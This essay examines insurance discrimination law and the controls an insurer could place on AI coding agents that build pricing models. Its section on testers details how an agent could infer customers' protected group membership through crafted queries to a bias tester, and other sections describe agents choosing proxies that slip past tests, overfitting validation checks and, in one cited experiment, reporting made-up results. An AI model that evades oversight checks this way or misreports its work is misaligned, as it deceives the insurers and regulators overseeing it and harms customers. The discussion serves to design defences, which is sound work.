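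In August 2025, the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, issued an opinion on AI systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor treats as high-risk. The opinion, addressed to national supervisors, applies existing insurance law. EIOPA expects insurers to match their controls to the risk and to attend to fairness, data quality, records, explanation and human oversight. A car insurer that used an AI agent to build its model would have to explain the model and produce records of its development, but EIOPA does not prescribe a particular test for proxies.

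The United Kingdom has an outcome rule that is older than any of these. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral practice is indirect discrimination if it puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and is not a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The Act has exceptions for insurers that rely on suitable evidence about age or disability, but none that lets them price by race.

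In the postal example, a claimant could show that members of a racial group pay more because of the zone price. The insurer would then have to justify that price. Matching premiums to risk is probably a legitimate aim, so the dispute would be about proportionality. The insurer could easily defend the $40 for busier streets. It would struggle more to defend the $60, because a court could ask why the insurer did not use a correction that removes the $60 and keeps the $40. The insurer might answer that rivals would undercut it.

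Intent is not part of this test, but it can affect the remedy. If the insurer did not intend to discriminate, a county court must consider other remedies before it awards damages. An insurer whose AI agent picked the variable could benefit from this rule, unless the insurer had learned of the effect and kept the variable.

### Federal pressure on the states

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws and threatened to withhold some federal grants (Levy, 2026, *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations*). The order singled out Colorado's general AI law of 2024 as "excessive State regulation" (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*). That law is separate from the state's 2021 insurance law.

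The AI developer x.AI sued in April 2026 to overturn the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department intervened on its side. Levy wrote in June that the White House had shown no sign of going to court against a state's AI law. That is consistent with the intervention only if Levy meant that the government had not started a case of its own.

Colorado replaced the law in May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, along with mandatory risk programmes and annual impact assessments. It instead requires notices to consumers, records and, in some cases, human review. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless x.AI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Insurers subject to the 2021 insurance law automatically count as compliant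 with the new act in their insurance business. The 2021 law stays in place, but these insurers gain none of the new duties towards consumers, although the act lets the insurance commissioner write separate notice rules for them.

A June 2026 draft bill in the US House of Representatives would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models but not the use of AI (Rozen and Shepardson 2026, *US House Lawmakers Release Draft Bill to Prohibit State AI Rules*). A state rule about insurance prices would probably have survived because it concerns use, but a rule requiring developers to test coding agents for proxies before release would have been more vulnerable. Congress had not enacted a ban by early December.

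State insurance law also has some protection under the McCarran–Ferguson Act: a federal statute does not override it unless the statute specifically relates to insurance. At the seminar Nibbelin describes, the head of NCOIL said state legislators worry that federal action on AI will ignore this protection. Godfread, the North Dakota commissioner, warned at the same event against putting insurers under federal AI rules written for many industries. Congress could still override state insurance rules if it did so explicitly.

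In lending, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has also removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Black and colleagues point out that the Act itself may still prohibit disparate impact, and that courts have consistently found that it does.

Regulation B does not govern insurance prices, so the change neither permits nor forbids any rating factor. It could still affect insurers indirectly. Lenders have searched for less discriminatory models for decades, and New York asks insurers to do a similar search. If lenders stop paying for this work, insurers may have fewer specialists and tools available to them.

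### Who is liable for an agent's choice

An insurer is responsible for a price even when no employee selected the variable used to set it. Godfread told the seminar that ultimate responsibility lies with the insurance company and its board. Under Colorado's regulation, an insurer that buys a model from a vendor remains responsible for meeting every requirement. The insurer's annual report must also give the title and qualifications of each person responsible for compliance.

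When a health insurer uses an algorithm to help decide whether to authorise treatment, Colorado's regulation requires a health-care provider acting for the insurer to be ultimately responsible for any refusal. It has no equivalent rule for premiums, so it does not require a person to approve each rating factor that an AI agent adds.

An insurer responsible for a model is liable only if someone can prove a violation. Where the law prohibits only intentional discrimination, the insurer may have a good defence until an employee learns that a variable in the model stands in for a prohibited factor. Under Colorado's definition or the UK's Equality Act, the case depends on the variable's effect and whether that effect is justified, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI agent chose the variable.

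*Senate Bill 26-189* states that using automated technology is no defence to a discrimination claim. It divides fault between the technology's developer and the business that uses it according to each one's share of the blame, so vendors may share the cost. It also voids contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination, though either can buy insurance against such claims. These provisions concern claims under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws, and it is uncertain how far they will affect insurance pricing because insurers are treated separately.

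A developer is liable under the act only if the customer used the product in a way the developer intended, marketed or agreed to. A company that sells an agent specifically for insurance pricing could easily meet this condition. If the maker of a general coding agent had never offered it for such decisions, it probably would not. An insurer that used a general agent to build its own model would then bear any fault alone.

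The EU's AI Act would lead to a similar result for life and health insurance. It defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name. An insurer that has an agent build a high-risk pricing system for its own use would therefore have the duties of both a provider and a user.

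## Controls on the agent and its workflow

An insurer that is liable for its agent's choices has a strong reason to control how the agent works. The closest precedent is US lending, where lenders have run programmes against algorithmic discrimination for decades. People, rather than AI agents, built most of the lenders' models, so any lesson for an insurer's agent has to be inferred.

### How lenders keep race out of their models

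In their 35 interviews, Black and colleagues found that lenders' methods vary widely but share a few basic steps. A lender first rates each model by how directly it affects customers. Reviewers then examine the model's variables. A former regulator said that lenders often sort these into three lists: red for variables that modellers may not use, yellow for those that need further analysis, and green for those with a clear and defensible connection to credit.

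Many lenders also separate the people who build models from the people who test them. Only the testers have data on race, which they usually estimate from names and addresses. At some lenders, the builders cannot see the test results. If a model fails, the testers tell the builders to change it but not what to change, and several interviewees found this deeply frustrating. A few lenders now let builders run the tests themselves, but only after the builders have settled on their most accurate model.

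When a model has a disparate impact, most lenders look for an alternative by removing one variable at a time and refitting. One interviewee said this method no longer works, and the postal example shows how it can fail. Suppose the insurer bans the zone, and its agent instead uses 20 products, each bought by 60% of the protected group and 40% of everyone else. If the agent makes the best use of them, members of the group pay about $61 more than non-members on average, almost the same as the $60 gap when the model used the zone. Removing any one product narrows the gap only to about $59.

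A few lenders search much more widely, building thousands of models and choosing the least discriminatory of those within 1% to 2% of the best performance. An agent could do this with little effort, but it would need a rule for when to stop, because another attempt might always find a better model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) offers tools for showing that a firm has searched enough. An insurer that measured performance by squared error on claims would need a much tighter tolerance, because even charging everyone the same price would come within 1% of the best score.

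Other lenders accept no loss of performance. One interviewee recalled modellers arguing that a change of 0.000001 in AUC mattered. Another asked why a lender that lets a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before refitting it cannot accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. The business side usually decides, and it can overrule the testers.

One outside specialist told Black and colleagues that they had not seen regular bias testing or mitigation in insurance, and that insurers would do it only if required to. This is one person's experience, but it fits the finding that regulators' examinations drive most of this work in lending. The interviewees included no one from smaller lenders, and some may have described their firms too favourably.

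The legal pressure behind these programmes has since weakened. The federal rule that removes disparate impact from Regulation B had an effective date of 21 July 2026, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). Lenders still have reason to test, because the Fair Housing Act and many state laws still impose liability for disparate impact, as Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* points out.

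### Instructions, variable lists and outside data

A written instruction is the easiest control to apply to an agent. In experiments, naming the forbidden columns worked far better than asking the agent to be fair. But an agent can follow that instruction and still combine permitted columns into a proxy for a prohibited one.

An insurer can make the limit firmer by building it into the software the agent runs in. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, did this with agents that develop machine-learning models. They kept the validation data used to score the models out of the agents' workspace, so the agents could learn about it only through a program that returned limited answers. An insurer could protect its data on race or sex in the same way, without relying on the agent to obey.

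Lenders and California's car insurance rules already use approved lists of variables. For an agent, the list would have to cover the columns it creates as well as the ones it receives. Software could trace each new column to its sources and reject any that came from a forbidden one. This would catch "area_loss", the column of average past losses by postcode, if the insurer had banned postcodes. It would not catch the 20 products, because each has a correlation of only 0.2 with group membership and could easily get onto the approved list. Forbidding the agent to count a customer's purchases would not help much either, since a model with a separate coefficient for each product can produce much the same prices.

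In its guidance on reviewing predictive models, the NAIC (2020) suggests that regulators find out where an insurer's outside data came from and whether the data obviously correlate with protected classes. It also suggests asking which variables went into any score the model uses. An insurer could go further by denying its agent internet access and giving it a fixed set of tables. The agent could then no longer look up a neighbourhood's ethnic composition, but any proxies in the insurer's own files would remain.

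A language model also contains outside knowledge from its training, so an agent without internet access could still write a table of first names common among women and match it to the customer file. A reviewer might notice such a table in the code. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their own controls, which an agent could bypass if it had memorised the validation data during training.

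### A penalty for proxies

Instead of restricting the data, an insurer could change the score that the agent tries to improve:

score = average squared error + λ × (borrowed amount)²

A lower score is better, and λ is the weight on the penalty for the borrowed amount. In the postal example, if the average price stays at $470, the best-scoring prices have a borrowed amount of 60/(1 + 4λ) dollars.

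| λ | Price difference between zones | Borrowed amount | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $60 | 1,600 |
| 0.25 | $70 | $30 | 1,825 |
| 1 | $52 | $12 | 2,176 |
| 5 | $43 | $3 | 2,416 |

The penalty gives the agent a reason to abandon a proxy, which a variable list does not. But the penalty never removes the borrowed amount completely, whereas averaging out the attribute can, and someone has to choose λ. The insurer must also decide whether to penalise only the borrowed amount or the whole gap between the groups' average prices.

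Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) note in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that penalties applied during fitting can balance fairness and accuracy well but often suit only one type of model. An agent tries many types, so the insurer could apply the penalty to each finished model instead. Samad and colleagues also report that a related method reduced racial disparities in mortgage approvals by 13% without reducing accuracy.

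Most lenders avoid such methods because they fear that any use of race while building a model could count as disparate treatment. Lawyers at one firm, however, accepted using demographic data to score finished models during a search, because the data did not directly alter any model. A proxy penalty for AI agents that build insurance models is still a proposal, and it would cover only the attributes that the insurer measured. An agent penalised for using proxies for race could still use proxies for sex, and Black and colleagues report that lenders struggle to reduce disparities for every protected group at once.

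### What a tester's answers reveal

A separate tester can calculate the penalty, or pass or fail each model, without giving the agent data on group membership, and it also keeps the agent from grading its own work. How much the tester catches depends on its rule. One lender compares the gap in its model's predictions with the gap in past defaults, and considers the model low-risk if the predicted gap is no larger. An insurer with a similar rule would approve the blind prices in the postal example, which would also be allowed under one reading of Colorado's law.

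The tester's answers can also reveal the data it is protecting. Hamman, Chen and Dutta (2022) prove this for models that accept or reject people in *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?*, and the same arithmetic works for prices. For example, an agent submits prices for a test file of 1,000 customers, half of them in the protected group, and learns the gap between the group's average price and everyone else's (the first minus the second). It then raises one customer's price by $100 and resubmits. The gap grows by 20 cents if that customer is in the group and shrinks by 20 cents if not.

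The two sets of prices are almost identical, so the second request would not look suspicious. The agent could identify everyone's group in about 1,000 queries by repeating the request for each customer. It would need far fewer if one group were much smaller than the other. It could then learn which names and purchases are associated with group membership and build a more accurate proxy.

One lender lets its modellers use an automatic bias estimator without seeing anyone's race, but limits the number of runs. A lawyer there explained that someone could otherwise run 150 versions through the tool as a "backhanded way of getting to the demographic information". An agent could easily automate those runs, which would be tedious for a person.

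A cap on queries is not enough if the answers are exact. The agent could raise three customers' prices at once, by $100, $200 and $400. Each of the eight possible combinations of members and non-members would change the gap by a different amount, so one answer would reveal which of the three are members. Rounding the answers to the nearest $10 would usually hide such small changes in the gap, but the agent could raise the prices by more.

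Hamman and colleagues propose adding random noise to each answer, so that one person's membership has little effect on the answers the agent receives. The noise makes the bias test less precise. The insurer would still need a cap on submissions, because an agent could cut the noise to a tenth by submitting nearly the same model 100 times and averaging the answers.

Another option is to give the agent less information after each query. Bertran and colleagues told their agents only whether a new model was better than the best one so far. They allowed 50 queries and stopped a run after seven improvements. Across eight data sets, agents with this yes-or-no feedback did as well as agents that saw full scores. The limits allow only about 16 million sequences of answers, or 24 bits of information. If an insurer used the same limits for a bias test, the answers could reveal the group membership of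 about two dozen customers, but not of thousands.

Limiting the answers also makes the test more trustworthy. For scores between 0 and 1, such as accuracy, Bertran and colleagues derive a limit on how far a model's test result can be from its true performance:

error ≤ √( ln(2N/δ) / 2n )

Here n is the number of test records, N is the number of answer sequences that could have led to the model, and δ is the accepted chance that the error exceeds the limit. With 5,000 records and 95% confidence across all seven improvements, the error is at most 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. An insurer would have to adapt the formula for a price gap measured in dollars.

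The tests of yes-or-no feedback measured performance, not bias. Such feedback would probably work less well when an agent has to repair a specific proxy, because the agent cannot learn from "no better" which variable to change. Lenders' modellers have the same difficulty when they cannot see why a model failed.

### Models that pass without losing their proxies

Even an agent that learns nothing about individual customers can end up with a model that passes the test but still uses proxies. Suppose the tester rejects any column whose correlation with group membership exceeds 0.5. A model that uses the postal zone fails, but one that uses the 20 products passes, and members still pay $61 more. The most accurate models that pass will tend to contain information about membership in a form the test does not examine. An agent that selects for accuracy will therefore favour such proxies without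 intending to evade the test. Trying more models makes it more likely to find one.

Luck can also make a discriminatory model look fair. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, used mortgage data from Boston to train four types of model to give men and women similar approval rates. They repeated this with ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression had the largest average gap in approval rates, at 20%, about twice that of the others. But in one of the ten splits its gap was only 6.7%, and it looked like the fairest. When they trained it in one area of Boston and tested it in another, its gap grew from 8.7% to 30.6%.

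Evidence on how often agents exploit such luck is mixed. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict an AI model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent could check its methods against six models, and over 34 attempts it cut the error on these from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which the researchers had withheld from the agent, the error rose from 3.90 points to 4.00, so none of the apparent progress carried over.

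Bertran and colleagues found much less of this. With at least 5,000 validation examples, their agents' gains carried over to new data as long as the agents saw only scores. When they gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise performance by any means, 38 of 102 models did more than 10% better on that data than on new data. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Insurers have plenty of claims records but often only a small sample with reliable data on race, so their bias tests may be closer to the case with six models.

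### Fresh data and a test held back until the end

An insurer could use different customers for every test so that the agent can't adapt to one sample, but this requires a lot of data. With 100,000 policies, the coefficient-shift test's estimate is usually within $19 of the true $60 borrowed in the postal example. If the insurer divided those policies into ten samples, each estimate would usually be within only about $60, which is too imprecise to distinguish the proxy from no proxy. Waiting for new customers would avoid this loss of precision but could delay the model by a year or more.

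Statisticians have designed ways to reuse a sample more safely. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a program that adds noise to its answers and stops answering once a fixed number of ideas have overfit. It can check a very large number of ideas if few of them overfit. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) finds that, for a related method, the data required grow with the square root of the number of queries. If an agent asked 5,000 questions where a modeller would have asked 50, the insurer would need about ten times as many customers whose group it knew.

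A test held back until the end is simpler. The insurer sets aside some customers and gives the agent no results from them during the search. It should also hold back a different kind of test, because repeating the original test on new customers would not expose a proxy that it cannot detect. If the tester has been checking columns for correlation, for instance, the final test could examine whether complete prices rise and fall with the probability of group membership, which would expose the 20 products.

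The final test uses data that the insurer could have used to fit the model, and a failure may waste the whole search. Each test sample also works only once, because if the insurer tells the agent why the model failed and lets it try again, the agent can start adapting to that sample too. Black, Gillis and Hall recommend that firms register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis. An insurer could also decide beforehand what it will do if the model fails, so that no one facing a deadline keeps testing until something passes. These are proposals, and none of the lenders' routines that Black and colleagues describe includes such a final test.

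### A record of everything the agent tried

Some regulators already ask about variables that an insurer considered but did not use. Arizona's insurance regulator, for example, asks how the insurer removed them (Arizona DIFI, 2024). The NAIC calls for records of a model's versions, changes and access, but deferred guidance on "data dredging", the search for chance patterns in data.

A complete record of an agent's search would list every column it created, every model it fitted and every query it sent to the tester. The insurer could use the number of attempts to set stricter significance tests, and could check for runs of nearly identical queries that might reveal group membership. If the insurer later found a proxy, it could look up in the record when the agent added it.

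The software around the agent should write this record, because an agent in one experiment reported made-up results when none of its programs had run. At least one vendor sells something similar. The pricing-software company Akur8 launched agents in the second quarter of 2026 that log and timestamp every step, according to *Building AI that Actuaries Can Trust* (D'Alançon, 2026). D'Alançon is Akur8's chief operating officer, so this is evidence of what insurers can buy, not of how they use it.

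A log does not show why a variable works. It might show how much the postal zone improved the score, but not that $60 of the zone's effect came from group membership. Bertran and colleagues suggest another check, in which a fresh agent tries to rebuild a model from a short description. With descriptions of at most 128 tokens (short pieces of text), this check flagged all 38 of their overfitted models and only 6 of the other 64. It would not flag a proxy, because a rule such as "charge more in zone 1" fits easily in a short description.

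### Sign-off by an actuary

Human approval is the most familiar of these controls. In the workflows that Richardson and colleagues sketch, actuaries keep authority over rates and filings. United Policyholders' *Regulators and the Predictive Modeling Challenge* quotes Andrews, an actuary who recalled that the legal department at a company where she had worked approved every variable in her models. She doubted that other companies did the same.

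Approval of this kind can stop variables that nobody can explain, and it makes a particular person responsible for the decision. But an agent can easily create too many variables for an actuary to review. Reviewing 300 at ten minutes each would take 50 hours. Richardson and colleagues warn that people may rely too heavily on automated checks, which is more likely when there is too much to read. An insurer could limit the number of new variables the agent may submit for approval, though this would make the model somewhat less accurate.

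The reviewer also needs the power to refuse approval. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) calls for "effective challenge" by people with expertise, independence and enough standing to force changes. The guidance is for banks and is not enforceable, but its description of a reviewer would also suit an insurer. An actuary does not meet that description if a manager can overrule the actuary's refusal, as executives can in lending.

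Even an independent actuary could approve the postal zone as a rating factor, because it passes the usual test of actuarial justification. An actuary who also received the tester's results would see how much of the zone's effect comes from its correlation with a prohibited factor, and would have grounds to return the model for revision.
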